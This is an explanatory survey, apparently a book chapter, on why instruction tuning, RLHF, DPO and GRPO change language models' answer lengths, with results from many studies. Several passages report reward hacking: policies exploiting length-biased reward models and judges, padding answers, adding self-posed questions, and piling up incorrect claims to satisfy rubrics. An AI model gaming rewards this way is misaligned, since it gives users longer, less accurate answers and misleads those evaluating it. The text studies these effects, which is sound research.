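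Recent models are often trained with many kinds of reward, but each answer receives only one. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, for example, used a different checker for each kind of task. For code, Ettinger and colleagues tried both a reward equal to the share of tests a program passes and a stricter one that gives 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with exact matching for some problems, program execution for code, and learned reward models where correct answers can take many forms.

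Using the right checker for each task avoids asking one reward model to judge everything. But it doesn't balance several qualities within an answer.

The trade-offs between tasks now depend partly on how many prompts of each kind the developer includes and on the scale of the rewards. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have largely removed differences in scale, but Ettinger and colleagues left it out. If half the answers to a maths problem get 1 and half get 0, their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. If half the answers to a chat prompt get 0.8 and half get 0.7, the advantages are only 0.05 and −0.05. The maths problem then produces an update roughly ten times as strong, which in effect gives chat a small weight even if the developer never set one.

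## How instruction tuning sets response length

Developers seldom specify a target length for instruction tuning, but they set one through the demonstrations. Each demonstrated answer ends with an end-of-sequence token that counts toward the loss, so the model learns to stop where the demonstrator did and not earlier.

Suppose a model gives the end token the same probability $p$ at every position. The average length of its answers, counting the end token, is then:

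$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,(1-p)^{n-1}\,p = \frac{1}{p}$$

If a model has a 1% chance of ending its answer at each token, its answers average 100 tokens, and at 0.5% they average 200. A drop of half a percentage point, which would be hard to notice at any single position, therefore doubles the average length.

Suppose a model has the same probability $p$ of stopping after each token. A demonstration of $T$ tokens contains $T-1$ positions where the writer continued and one where the writer stopped, so these choices add $-(T-1)\log(1-p) - \log p$ to the loss. Over a whole dataset, this is lowest when $p$ is one divided by the average length of the demonstrations. The model's average response would then be as long as the average demonstration.

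A tuned model gives the end token a very low probability inside a sentence and a higher one where a demonstrator might have finished, such as after the last step of a recipe. If the probability were instead 1% at every position, many answers would break off in mid-sentence, half would end by token 69, and 5% would run past token 300.

Instruction-tuned models also largely set an answer's length before writing it. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that a linear formula could predict the length from a tuned model's internal state at the end of the prompt. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found much the same at the first answer token. The opening words may be part of the reason. A Llama model explaining gradient descent began with a bold heading, which suits a long article, but began with a plain sentence when the prompt included an extra constraint.

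Base models learn where documents end, but this does little to help them end an answer. In tests for *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the base version of Llama 3 8B averaged 1,935 words per answer, although every prompt stated a word limit. Many answers probably continued until the program cut them off at 4,096 tokens. After instruction tuning and DPO on 3,200 human-written examples, the model averaged 202 words. The handwritten rule in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* about ending answers addressed the same problem.

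Diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes rather than from left to right, also have to learn where to stop. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how one such model, LLaDA, was trained with extra end tokens added to short demonstrations and included in the loss.

### Academic answers and chatbot answers

Answers in academic datasets are often very short, because a program can easily check short answers. If a demonstration answers a question about sentiment with "positive" and stops, the end token is one of only two predictions in the loss. A model tuned on many such examples, as FLAN was, learns to stop usually after a few words and tends to answer open questions briefly too. Chatbot answers may be hundreds of tokens long, so a model tuned on them writes paragraphs.

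*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the lengths of instructions and answers in different datasets. In Science Literature, a collection of tasks about research papers, instructions were on average 24.7 times as long as answers. At that ratio, a 1,000-token prompt comes with an answer of about 40 tokens. In Tulu V2, a general collection for training assistants, answers were about twice as long as instructions.

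Answer lengths also vary among chat datasets, and tuned models roughly follow them. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tuned Llama-2-7B on several datasets and measured its answers to the 805 requests in AlpacaEval 2. After tuning on Alpaca's 52,000 mostly brief answers, it averaged 586 characters, or about 93 words. After tuning on LIMA, it averaged 1,360 characters, or about 215 words. (The paper's table doesn't name the unit, but its figure of 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo fits characters, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports 324 words for that model on the same test.)

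The average length of the training answers doesn't fully determine how long a model's answers are. LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as the longest 1,000 in Alpaca, yet on five other sets of requests, models tuned on the two datasets wrote answers of similar length. The prompts probably explain part of this, since a model can learn to write pages when asked for a short story and still answer an ordinary question in a paragraph.

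Current models differ widely in how long their answers usually are. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. With no length limit, the average answer ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. Reinforcement learning also changes length, so instruction tuning alone doesn't explain these figures.

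### The thousand longest answers

In early 2024, the usual advice was to tune on a small number of excellent examples, such as LIMA's hand-picked set. Zhao and colleagues tried a much cruder rule, keeping only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. They compared this dataset with LIMA, all of Alpaca, and AlpaGasus-1k, the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 had scored highest. GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest answers only 3.5 out of 5, so few of them were in AlpaGasus-1k.

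The LIMA model came closest to matching the Llama-2-7B model tuned on the longest answers. With GPT-4 judging responses to 1,030 requests, the longest-answer model beat LIMA 46.3% of the time, lost 28.3% and tied the rest. Google's PaLM 2, used as a second judge, also preferred the longest-answer model. That model won 72.1% of the time and lost 9.9% against a model tuned on 1,000 random Alpaca answers, and won 97.0% of the time against one tuned on the 1,000 shortest.

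The rule worked less well in some cases. With the larger Llama-2-13B, the judges preferred the model tuned on LIMA. In Evol-Instruct, a dataset with better answers than Alpaca's, the longest 1,000 examples beat a random 1,000 by only 39.7% to 31.2%.

### Detail or only length

Language model judges tend to favour longer answers, so these wins might reflect length alone. The table gives Llama-2-7B's results against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates not corrected for length.

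| Demonstrations | Answer length (characters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 586 | 2.74% |
| AlpaGasus-1k | 745 | 2.69% |
| LIMA | 1,360 | 2.74% |
| Alpaca, longest 1,000 | 1,810 | 3.16% |
| The same 1,000, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 1,732 | 6.00% |
| Evol-Instruct, longest 1,000 | 1,866 | 4.09% |
| Evol-Instruct, 1,000 with the highest scores | 1,156 | 4.32% |

Longer answers alone did little to raise the win rate. The LIMA model's answers were more than twice as long as those of the model tuned on all of Alpaca, but its win rate was the same. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the longest Alpaca answers to improve their structure and detail, the tuned model's win rate nearly doubled, although its own answers became slightly shorter. In Evol-Instruct, tuning on the highest-scoring examples worked a little better than tuning on the longest ones, with answers 38% shorter.

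Zhao and colleagues also compared answers of similar length by preventing the two rival Alpaca models from producing the end token until after the 150th token. Both judges still clearly preferred the model tuned on the longest answers. The comparison was unfair to the rival models, because a model that has finished its answer but can't stop has to pad it.

Their next test controls better for length. Using Mistral-7B models, they asked the model tuned on all of Alpaca for a certain number of paragraphs, which raised its average answer to 197 tokens, compared with 184 for their own model without that request. They lengthened the AlpaGasus-1k model's answers in the same way, to 143 tokens, and shortened their own model's to 158 by asking for as few words as possible. Their model won both comparisons with both judges. Human judges, told to ignore length, preferred the Llama-2-7B version of their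 model to the full-Alpaca model in 71.0% of 425 judgments.

During tuning on the rewritten examples, the average answer length fell after an early stage while the win rate kept rising. If the model had been learning only to write more, both should have kept rising. It may have first learned to write longer answers and later learned where to end them.

These results suggest that long demonstrations teach a model to include detail but don't give it the knowledge to get the details right. Asked for a five-day tour of Switzerland, the model tuned on the longest answers suggested particular museums, cable cars and boat trips, while the full-Alpaca model's itinerary included the same cities twice. But the more detailed itinerary also recommended a nonexistent cheese, which it described as famous. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the base model's knowledge. The demonstrations may also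 have contributed, because a model that has learned to include details will do so even when it lacks accurate ones.

Choosing the longest answers also selects the requests that called for them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of longer answers from the effect of more demanding requests.

### When the instruction is longer than the answer

Brief answers cause another problem, which is that they give the model little to learn from. When only the answer's tokens count toward the loss, the model can memorise them after a few passes through the data. Shi and colleagues included the instruction's tokens in the loss as well. If the instruction is $k$ times as long as the answer, the share of counted predictions that come from the instruction is:

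$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

This is about 96% for Science Literature and about a third for Tulu V2, so the change matters much more for datasets with brief answers. Training on the instructions raised Llama-2-7B's win rate on an older version of AlpacaEval from 4.4% to 9.8% with one selection of 13,533 mostly academic examples, but left it at about 33% with LIMA, where the answers are long. The benefit was also greater with fewer examples.

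Shi and colleagues think that including the instructions in the loss reduces overfitting. Their models trained this way had a higher loss on the training data but a lower loss on new data, and their answers were less similar to the training answers. Whether to leave prompts out of the loss therefore depends partly on how long the prompts and responses are. Including prompts doesn't make up for short demonstrations, though. The model still learns to stop early, and 9.8% is far below what the same base model achieved with LIMA.

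### Whether tuned models obey a stated limit

A default length matters less if users can change it by asking. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tested whether models obey a word limit by adding one to each of 802 AlpacaEval requests. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that three leading models had given to that request without a limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit by at least one word 49.3% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 37.0%, and the much weaker Llama 3 8B Instruct only 7.0%.

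*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It tested 26 models at ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, and 19 of the models scored above 90 out of 100 when the prompt said "at most". But half of those limits were 512 words or more, and a typical answer is already shorter than that. The models did much worse on exact targets. 23 of them scored below 60, and the best, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, scored 75.4. An answer 20% longer than an exact target scores 67, and one 20% shorter scores 37.

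By 2026, leading models followed short length limits well on average. The table shows the average number of words that four of the eight models in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study wrote under different limits.

| Model | Limit of 50 | Limit of 200 | Limit of 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 190 | 732 | 441 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 185 | 504 | 268 |
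| Grok 4 | 36 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

The average answer from each of the eight models was shorter than every limit, although individual answers may have exceeded them. With a limit of 1,000 words, each model wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as with no limit, so the models seem to have responded to a maximum partly as they would to a request for longer answers.

Other models still write too much. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared seven models' aesthetic critiques with people's, which averaged 54 words. Without a target length, the models wrote three to seven times as many words as people did. When asked for 30 to 60 words, they averaged between 48 and 118, depending on the model and the prompt.

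These failures happen partly because models lose track of how much they have written. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), three small models estimated the length of their own text less accurately as it grew. Llama 3.1 8B was better at counting words than tokens, and it kept to word limits better than token limits. *BeLLMan* (2025) found that larger models generally came closer to a requested word count when summarising papers, and that adding the word "exactly" improved one model's results considerably.

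### Training a model to hit a length

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* trained models to obey length limits by adding preference comparisons whose prompts state a limit. Suppose an annotator preferred a 150-word answer to an 80-word one. That preference stands if the prompt sets a limit of 160 words, but it reverses if the limit is 100 words, because the longer answer exceeds it. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters exceeded the limit 65.8% of the time when trained with ordinary DPO and 7.1% of the time when trained with the added comparisons. With the added comparisons, the rate stayed below 10% even when the limits were a tenth as long.

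Demonstrations can also teach a model to meet a length requirement, and they are easy to make. In *Controlled Diversity*, Schenke and Baumann (2025) took existing answers, measured their length in characters, letters, seconds of speech or centimetres of printed text, and added that length to each prompt as a requirement. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B missed the target length by 108% on average. Three rounds of supervised tuning, of 128,000 examples each, reduced this to 6.05%.

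Schenke and Baumann then trained the tuned model with three other methods. ORPO, which combines imitation with comparisons, reduced the average miss to 3.12% and DPO reduced it to 4.64%, but PPO increased it to 7.16%. PPO had only a quarter as many examples as the other two, so this is weak evidence against it. None of this training carried over to requirements stated in words, which suggests that the model had learned to match answer lengths to numbers in particular units rather than a general sense of length.

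Supervised tuning had the opposite effect in the LARFT experiments. Zhang, Du and colleagues took four small instruction-tuned models and tuned them further on 8,732 demonstrations with target lengths between 10 and 4,000 words. All four became worse at following length instructions on LIFEBench. GRPO on the same prompts, with a reward that fell in proportion to how far the response was from the target length, made all four better.

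| Model | Before | Supervised tuning | GRPO | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.0 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9 | 29.0 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 42.6 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why supervised tuning failed. Long answers dominate the loss, since a 4,000-word answer contributes about 400 times as many predictions as a 10-word one. The demonstrations also contain no answers of the wrong length, so the model never learns to recognize one. Neither reason fully explains the conflict with the results of Schenke and Baumann, whose demonstrations also contained no answers of the wrong length. But they used about 15 times as many examples per round and tested on answers from the same source as their training data. Supervised tuning may need those conditions to teach length precisely.

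LARFT adds counting practice to GRPO by training the model to state how many words its own answers contain. This practice alone hardly changed how well the models followed length instructions, but reinforcement learning worked better after or alongside it. With LARFT, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the maths problems in GSM8K fell from 82.5% to 74.5%. Ordinary GRPO lowered the score by about as much, so the counting practice probably didn't cause the drop.

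## Why RLHF makes responses longer

Instruction tuning gives a model example responses whose length it can copy. RLHF usually sets no target length, but it makes high-reward responses more common, so the average length rises if those responses tend to be long.

Suppose that in the earlier example, answer A (short and correct) has 50 tokens, B (long and equally correct) has 200, and C (evasive) has 30. The reference model gives them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its answers average $0.6 \times 50 + 0.3 \times 200 + 0.1 \times 30 = 93$ tokens. The optimal policy averages about 134 tokens at $\beta = 1$ and about 167 at $\beta = 0.5$. The average rises because the policy gives B more often, even though the three answers themselves are unchanged.

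A small part of this growth is justified. If the reward model had given A and B the same reward of 1, the average at $\beta = 1$ would still have risen to about 97 tokens, because the evasive answer is the shortest and training makes it rarer. The other 37 tokens come from the extra point that the reward model wrongly gave B.

When training changes the policy only slightly, the increase in average length for a prompt is approximately:

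$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(\text{length},\, r\big)$$

The covariance is positive when longer answers to the same prompt tend to have higher rewards. In the example it is 38.4, close to the actual increase of 41 tokens at $\beta = 1$. The formula implies that even a weak link between length and reward can make answers much longer if $\beta$ is small enough.

### From a slight preference to a strong correlation

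The tendency toward longer responses begins with the people who compare answers. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the RLHF Book, Lambert writes that users often prefer long, complete answers to terse ones, and that a long answer can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. But Lambert also says people liked Meta's Llama 3 models partly because they were more succinct than their rivals.

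*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced what happens to this preference during RLHF, using three public datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies written by a language model that was told to be helpful in one reply and unhelpful in the other. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then used it with PPO to train an instruction-tuned Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

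| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt, and they are much stronger than the preferences in the first row would suggest. On WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that based its scores only on which answer was longer would score the longer one just 0.23 higher. But if a reward model learns little else, even a small advantage can account for most of the variation in its scores. The WebGPT reward model was only six percentage points more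 accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

To find out why, Singhal and colleagues recorded the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. In the pairs it learned easily, people had mostly preferred the longer answer. When it scored the rejected answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one. Length is easier to detect than accuracy or relevance, so the reward model relied on it more than the people who judged the answers had.

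### How much of the gain was length

Answers became longer on all three datasets. The true increase may be larger than the one measured, because the researchers cut answers off at 256 tokens. Answers on Stack averaged 257 tokens, which suggests that nearly all of them reached the limit.

Longer answers could still have earned higher rewards for reasons other than length. To check, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after RLHF within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, which gives the 2% in the table. Nearly all of the gain came from answers moving into longer bands.

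The 2% figure is somewhat unreliable, because few WebGPT answers from before and after RLHF were of similar length. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. This time, 15% of the gain was unrelated to length, although the total gain was only 0.20. The share was highest on Stack, perhaps because answers there could not get much longer.

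The next experiment did away with human preferences. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens in the answer and a target length $L$:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A simpler baseline sampled eight answers from the instruction-tuned model and kept the longest. The table shows win rates against the instruction-tuned model, with average lengths in brackets.

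| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned ones. With 500 test prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, the learned reward models contributed almost nothing beyond rewarding longer responses.

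Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length-only reward won 56% of comparisons, and its answers averaged 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Training for length must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding such as repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write longer answers. Results on WebGPT and RLCD were worse without the penalty, which fits this explanation.

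### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues then tried seven changes to the procedure. Four affected the PPO stage: strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards to a steady range, subtracting a penalty for length, and leaving long answers out of training.

The other three changed the reward model's training data. One discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. Another added pairs in which the losing answer came from a different prompt, so that the reward model had to take relevance into account. The last kept only pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

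The table gives the average length and the win rate against standard RLHF. A dash means that the reward did not rise during training or that the paper reports no result.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| No long answers | 127, 48% | – | – |
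| Balanced comparisons | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Unsure pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

The changes to PPO usually made answers shorter than standard RLHF did, but never as short as the instruction-tuned model's. They also lowered the reward every time, and no win rate reached 50%. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons.

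Balancing the comparisons produced the best result and some of the worst. On Stack, the policy's answers became shorter than the instruction-tuned model's, and judges preferred them to those from standard RLHF. On WebGPT, the reward model was only 52.6% accurate after balancing, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length was still 0.62 after balancing, so imbalanced data can't be the only cause of that correlation.

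These results suggest that the reward model is the main cause, and another test supports this. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons for harmlessness, where a brief refusal is often the safest answer. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO didn't make the answers longer. Whether PPO lengthens answers therefore depends on the reward.

The study has important limits. All the policies had 7 billion parameters, and the judges were language models simulating human annotators. These models may themselves be biased toward length. The reward models were also weak. One with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate, so the study doesn't show how a much better reward model would behave.

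### Why DPO lengthens answers too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it also makes answers longer. In Singhal and colleagues' DPO runs, the average answer grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) studied this growth in length with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In the preference data, preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. They averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 against 35.2 in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. But the DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them even longer.

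A DPO policy implies a reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and Park and colleagues measured how much that reward depended on length. It depended on length little or not at all for answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation for the policy's own answers. DPO never trains on new answers from the policy, so nothing in the data corrects this error.

A simplified calculation shows how a bias could be nearly invisible in the data but large elsewhere. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a model has the same chance of stopping after every token, and that DPO lowers it from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles the average length. Each additional token then raises the answer's log-ratio by:

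$$\log\frac{1 - 0.005}{1 - 0.01} \approx 0.005$$

The four-token average difference in Anthropic's data is then worth only 0.02, but a 400-token difference between two of the policy's own answers is worth 2. This is only an illustration, since real models don't stop at a constant rate. But it shows why checking a reward on the original comparisons can miss a length bias.

Answers also grew longer early in training. On the dialogue data, they were almost twice as long as the instruction-tuned model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate peaked at about the same time. Answers kept getting longer after that with no further gain in win rate. Park and colleagues suspect that the model trained with DPO first learned to exploit the GPT-4 judge's bias toward longer answers and then failed to learn subtler qualities. They tested only one model size, so this may not hold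 for larger models.

The problem has persisted since these small models. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), by developers of a company's in-house model, reports that DPO raised the average answer length of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on one test. When the developers switched to GRPO with a length-biased reward model and no length penalty, the policy began adding its own questions to its answers and answering those too.

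### More structure as well as more words

Longer answers often look different too. Lambert compares how two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model answer a prompt asking what RLHF is. One version has had only instruction tuning, and the other has also had DPO.

The instruction-tuned model's answer is four paragraphs of plain prose, about 290 words. It defines the method, explains why a reward can be hard to specify, and gives one sentence each to the method's challenges and applications. After DPO, the answer is about 560 words. It has two opening paragraphs, a numbered list of five features with bold labels, a bulleted list of four applications, a numbered list of four challenges, and a closing paragraph. The answer nearly doubled in length even though the developers had used a version of DPO that controls for it.

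The two answers contain broadly similar information, as Lambert says, but only the longer one explains that a model can infer a reward function from pairs of answers, which is central to RLHF. The shorter one mentions preferences only in a list of possible kinds of feedback. A reader who wanted to understand the method might therefore have a good reason to prefer the longer answer, though its list of applications is not one.

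Formatting can itself earn reward. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that can raise a reward model's scores. Headings and lists take up tokens, so rewarding formatting could make answers longer even if length itself had no effect on the reward.

### Two causes that don't involve preferences

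Some reinforcement learning algorithms lengthen answers because of how they average the loss. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's loss by the number of tokens in it. Suppose two wrong answers have 100 and 400 tokens, and both have an advantage of −1. Each token in the short answer then gets a weight of −0.01, and each token in the long one gets −0.0025. Training penalizes each token of the long answer less, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. Among correct answers, training reinforces each token of a short answer more, which favors shorter ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified this bias and proposed removing the division.

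Longer reasoning can also earn more reward because it solves more problems. Suppose a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token without dividing by length. *Cliff* (2026) measures the net pressure on length by adding up the advantages of all the tokens in a group. Because the answers' advantages sum to zero, this total simplifies to:

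$$\sum_i \hat{A}_i T_i = n_c \hat{A}_c \left(\bar{T}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{T}_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$, $n_c$ is the number of correct answers, $\hat{A}_c$ is their advantage, and the bars mark average lengths. If two correct answers with advantage 1 average 600 tokens, and two wrong answers with advantage −1 average 400, the total is 400, so training pushes toward longer answers. If the wrong answers were longer on average, training would push toward shorter ones.

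*Cliff* correctly concludes that a model can't exploit this kind of reward by adding length alone. But training can still reinforce useless text, because every token in a correct answer gets the same credit whether or not it helped. Wang and colleagues describe reasoning models that repeat thoughts or keep correcting themselves needlessly, especially when a reward model gives dense reasoning higher scores. They also cite evidence that reward models that score individual reasoning steps rate longer steps higher even when the logic is the same.

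In both cases, much of the added text may be in the reasoning before the final answer. A user who sees only the answer may not notice it, but the developer still pays to generate it.

### Whether longer answers are better

A longer answer can be more informative, and a reward model is then right to prefer it. Two examples from Singhal and colleagues show how much the value of added length varies. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before RLHF. After RLHF, it chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and explained why. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, it gave a one-sentence answer about muscle memory before RLHF. Afterwards, it wrote a long paragraph claiming that muscle control keeps sleepers upright and concluding that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

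*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) offers better evidence for the defence. Six language model judges graded answers against rubrics, which are lists of points that an answer should cover. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But across models with different writing styles, those whose answers were 2.3 times as long scored no better on average (0.868 against 0.875). The judges seem to have rewarded answers for covering more points, which often made them longer, rather than for length itself.

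This also means that a strong correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias. Some of the longer responses that Singhal and colleagues studied may have deserved their higher scores, although their experiment with a length-only reward makes it hard to believe that the reward models measured the quality of content well.

Asking a model for more detail can raise its score too. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prompted two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters and Qwen's from about 824 to 2,519, and both models' scores rose with length. A longer answer has more room to cover items on the rubric, but a doctor may not find the extra material useful.

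Training on such scores can make this a problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with a strong language model checking its answers against rubrics. As training went on, the answers became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Three leading models compared these answers with those from before training. They chose the new answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but chose the old answers on 78.4% when judging without them.

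On a seven-point scale, the new answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. With a reward like this, adding another claim can raise the score and seldom lowers it, even if the claim is wrong. The evidence is correlational, and all the judges were language models.

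Rubric rewards don't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on them cut the average final answer from 683 tokens to 364. People also sometimes prefer the longer answers that RLHF produces. Lambert gives the example of Starling Beta, a 2024 model whose answers grew longer under PPO while it rose ten places on Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Longer answers are therefore better in some models, but measuring length doesn't identify which ones. That requires checking whether the additional text is correct and relevant.

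### Newer reward models

Singhal and colleagues' reward models are now old, and some newer ones have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems from GSM8K. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

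| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest reward model, couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when padding made it longer. The four newer models all did worse when the correct answer was padded. They sometimes chose a wrong answer over a wordy correct one (44% of the time for AllenAI-Llama-8B), which is less sensible than preferring the more concise of two correct answers. Fein and colleagues link this to the training data, which the developers had selected to remove a preference for wordiness.

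Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, still tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models. The correlation between its scores and length was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. A reward model can penalise padded arithmetic and still score longer answers higher elsewhere, possibly because those answers are better.

Correlations between length and reward among answers to the same prompt matter more for RLHF, and these now seem to be small. On AlpacaEval prompts, they averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in Singhal and colleagues' study. *PIKA* (2025) found a moderate preference for longer answers when a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The model picked the longest answer 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance, and its chosen answers were on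 average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones.

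## Attempts to correct for length

Newer reward models depend less on length partly because developers have tried to correct for it. They can correct for length in the comparisons, the reward model, the training objective or the evaluation. Correcting the evaluation changes only a model's score, while the other corrections change the model itself.

### Filtering the comparisons

If preferred answers are usually longer than rejected ones, a developer can drop comparisons until the difference shrinks. Ettinger and colleagues filtered Olmo 3's comparisons for length before DPO, because the raw data strongly favoured longer answers. In a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model had judged, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer. Where the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a tiny one, the figure was 564 tokens. Nobody had judged those answers, so the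 gap reflects the larger model's tendency to write more rather than a preference for length, but DPO would still train a model to write longer answers.

The simplest filter drops every pair in which the preferred answer is longer by more than a set number of tokens. This also removes pairs in which the longer answer won because it was better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bu and colleagues (2025) balanced the comparisons by length, as Singhal and colleagues had done. The reward model became 3.2 points less accurate. After PPO, the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the instruction-tuned model. A GPT-4o judge preferred the policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and rejected them in 45%.

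Adding comparisons avoids this loss of data. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) added artificial pairs designed to separate length from content. According to Lamparth and colleagues, these pairs raised a small model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 19% to 37% and made its answers shorter.

### Splitting the reward

ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a reward model with two outputs that add up to the usual reward:

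$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

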